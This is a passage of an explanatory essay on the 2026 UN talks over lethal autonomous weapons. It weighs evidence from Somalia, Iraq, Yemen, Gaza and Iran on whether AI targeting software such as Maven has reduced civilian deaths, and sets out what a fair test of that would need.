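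The group agreed on a weaker version in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version still requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability or reliability, the qualities Nolan thinks these weapons lack. Part of her point about foresight survived. The chair told a later meeting that the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that the weapons' effects "in different circumstances can be understood".

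Governments disagree about how much even this version demands. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control. It also opposes using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

Russia's position is the closest to Arkin's claim. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the week after the group adopted its report, records the Russian delegate saying that existing law fully applies and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He also said that the weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Arkin, by contrast, wants armies to hold off until researchers have shown that the weapons are safe. The United States asked for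 several more years of work on how existing law applies, and India also wanted deliberations to continue. Austria answered that more deliberation would settle nothing and called for treaty negotiations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, as naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

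The decision fell to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by a treaty supporter who works with Lex International, describes how the majority then gave way. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and at about half past three on the Saturday morning "elaborate" replaced it. The text also lost a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず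 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Supporters of a treaty have another way to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the members, 65 or more, can have a negotiating conference convened. In September, 70 members supported negotiations, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Human Rights Watch, though some may not want to proceed without the major military powers. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them outside the convention. A treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would not bind them. Taniel Yusef, who gave evidence with Nolan, told the Lords that a treaty without Russia would still be viable, because international law sets a standard even for states that break it.

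## Has automation in targeting reduced civilian deaths?

Part of Nolan's case would stand even if the machines were accurate. In her March 2020 slides, she quotes Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google Cloud, as saying of the Maven contract that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Nolan retorts, "It'll save lives, they said", and then quotes Bruce Cronin, a political scientist, and Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist. Cronin writes that accuracy encourages commanders to add targets "deeply embedded in civilian areas". Gusterson, writing about American drone strikes in the Waziristan region of Pakistan, argues that a false belief that drones always minimise suffering hid the fact that their operators had relaxed their standards.

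If new software halves an air force's average from 0.5 civilian deaths per strike to 0.25, but finds targets so quickly that strikes rise from 100 to 300, total deaths rise from 50 to 75. Cronin's point is about which targets commanders choose, and that choice can raise even the average. Suppose a weapon kills 0.2 civilians per strike on isolated targets and 2 per strike in towns, so a commander refuses to use it in towns. A new weapon halves both figures, and he now attacks 50 targets in towns as well as the usual 100 isolated ones. Deaths rise from 20 to 60, and the average per strike doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the new weapon kills fewer civilians per strike on both kinds of target.

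Other campaigners make the same argument. Liz O'Sullivan, who quit an AI company in 2019 because it would not promise to stay out of autonomous weapons, told Angwin (2021) that she had never seen evidence that computers identify human qualities better than people do. Even if they were slightly more accurate, she said, "we have to also add scale", because an army would send a thousand drones rather than one. In May 2025 ICRAC told a UN meeting that autonomous weapons were likely to increase civilian harm. It based this forecast on the use of other AI systems in current wars, particularly those that produce lists of targets faster than people can check them.

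Defenders of the weapons can reply that this is a complaint about commanders. A government could buy a more accurate weapon and keep its old limits on where to strike and how many civilian deaths to risk. Such limits can work. David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that at first every bomb dropped in the country needed a four-star general's approval.

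Deptula thinks the limits also led to deaths. Because of them, the Americans passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and Deptula asks how many people died as a result. Extra strikes might save civilians if they shorten a war or replace something worse, such as shelling. But nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred without those strikes, and Nolan's slides include a warning from Gusterson that Americans have long used such imagined alternatives to justify new weapons, starting with the atomic bomb. Limits also protect civilians only while a government keeps them in place.

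### Maven in Somalia

In Somalia, the United States reportedly loosened its limits in the same year that it introduced targeting software. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians. Airwars published it jointly with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. The date of the software's arrival comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*: in December 2017, the US military began using Maven's computer vision at Baledogle, an airbase where it had special forces. The casualty figures come from Airwars' own records. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date, from which the deaths per strike follow:

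| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19. The rise in the rate is also less certain than the rise in the number of strikes. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with numbers that small, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5.

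The rules for strikes had changed as well. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement that the military be nearly certain a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof about whom the military could target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both strict and loose rules.

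The figures therefore don't support the claim that AI made the strikes safer, but they also don't show that it made them more dangerous. The software might have prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused more. The Intercept acknowledged that other factors contributed, and said that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it.

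The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which took over much of the Maven work after Google left, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The US military has reported far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than Airwars has. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near the town of El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, and The Intercept (2019) reported that these were the only two civilian deaths the command had acknowledged.

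Independent counts disagree too. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the research institute New America, which counted between 6 and 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. Even its upper figure is less than half of Airwars' minimum for two of those years. Airwars' earlier summary page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The minimums in the new investigation total 104 for just four years, which is above the bottom of that range. Perhaps the investigation includes alleged strikes that the summary leaves out.

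### Why Maven is only indirect evidence

Maven is a decision-support system that proposes targets, but a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon would remove that human decision, so the Somali figures are only indirect evidence about such weapons. They show how a military behaved when software helped it find targets faster. They provide little evidence about the main benefit Arkin expects, that a machine without fear can hold its fire, because drone crews are already out of danger. Civilians still died in both periods, so fear for one's own life can't be the only cause of such deaths.

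The software was also at an early stage. Manson reports that the first Maven models had detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Newer models may do much better.

Better detection doesn't necessarily protect civilians, however. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never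 released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that might otherwise not have been attacked, and the mistake was in deciding who was in it.

### Iraq, Yemen, Gaza and Iran

More deaths have been recorded in later wars, but it is still hard to work out what the software contributed. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior American official said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military accepted that it had killed him. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the role of AI, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it. The spokesperson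 then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described, which means the military also can't tell whether strikes that used AI were safer than others.

The American campaign in Yemen in 2025 resembles the strike-count example. The United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks, and Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports at least 224 civilian deaths. That is about 0.2 deaths per strike, less than half the later rate in Somalia, though the sources may count strikes differently. But the total was nearly as high as the civilian death toll from the previous 20 years of American strikes in Yemen. Airwars does not say whether AI helped choose the targets, so the case is evidence about the effect of many strikes rather than about software.

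In Gaza, as in Somalia, targeting software seems to have arrived alongside looser limits on strikes. A *Washington Post* investigation, which Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict cited to Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that Israel's military used AI to generate new targets after it had run through a list compiled over years. The military also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for one high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Israel says human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law.

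The war in Iran in 2026 was larger and faster. In the late-March podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) put the number of targets that American forces had struck at 7,800, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Maven helped to find targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude sped up related work. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites a monitoring group's count of more than 1,700 civilian deaths.

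In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett use the Iranian deaths to question the promise of precision. They argue that AI has widened the range of people and objects that armies treat as targets, and that precision is a misleading measure if overall violence grows. They also point out that a strike counts as precise if it hits what it was aimed at, even if that was the wrong target. Their argument fits Cronin's, but a death toll cannot prove or disprove it, because Israel was also bombing Iran and nobody knows how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without AI. A campaign of that size might not have happened without the software.

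### Mistakes that software might prevent

The proponents' best evidence concerns human error. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper took a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Lawfare reports a similar result from a study of more than 2,000 incidents, and notes that an August 2022 Pentagon plan included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk.

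If software had prevented all those misidentifications, American forces would have caused about half as many civilian casualties in Afghanistan. But an army that halved civilian casualties per strike and then increased its strikes as much as the United States did in Somalia would still harm about 20 per cent more civilians than before.

Software might also help armies notice civilians near a genuine target. Palantir has demonstrated a program that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It can add newer information, such as phone locations and photographs from social media, and an officer confirms or rejects what it finds. The demonstration produced no casualty figures. Spink thinks AI could help armies improve their record on civilian harm, although she sees a tension between its speed and the time needed to check for civilians. An army could use such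 a program without buying an autonomous weapon, since a person still decides whether to attack.

Beldon (2015), a Royal Air Force officer, favours developing autonomous weapons. In his essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he concedes that Arkin's case relies mainly on human failings and not on the "as yet unproven virtues" of machines. In an introduction added in 2022, he points out that human beings committed the war crimes in Ukraine.

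People also sometimes show more restraint than the law requires. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. He believed bombing them would have been lawful. But the fire was doing little damage, and he and his wingman worried about the people nearby, so they dropped no bombs. A gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. A machine that blocked only unlawful attacks might have bombed the buildings.

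### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare similar missions under the same rules. An army could give targeting software to some randomly chosen teams and have the others work without it. People outside the army would count the dead. Researchers would record each team's number of strikes and how often it made mistakes, because a team with the software might make fewer mistakes per strike but still kill more civilians by carrying out more strikes.

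The test would also need roughly 700 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between harm in 1 strike in 7 and harm in 1 in 5. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the official count for the first eleven months of 2026. At that pace, 1,400 strikes would take about 12 years. A war like the one in Iran would involve that many within days, but investigators would struggle to examine them all properly.

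An army could begin by testing an autonomous weapon without letting it fire. The weapon would record what it would have attacked, and researchers would compare that record with the decisions of soldiers who saw the same scenes. This would help measure the weapon's error rate, but it would not show how enemies would try to deceive it or how often commanders would use it once they had it.

Researchers would also need information that militaries do not provide. Responsible Statecraft calls for mandatory disclosure of the algorithms involved when a military reviews a strike, and for independent investigations modelled on those for aviation accidents. Less information is now public about Somalia because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

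No known published study meets these conditions for either targeting software or autonomous weapons. The Airwars investigation includes independent counts and strike numbers, but it cannot separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules.
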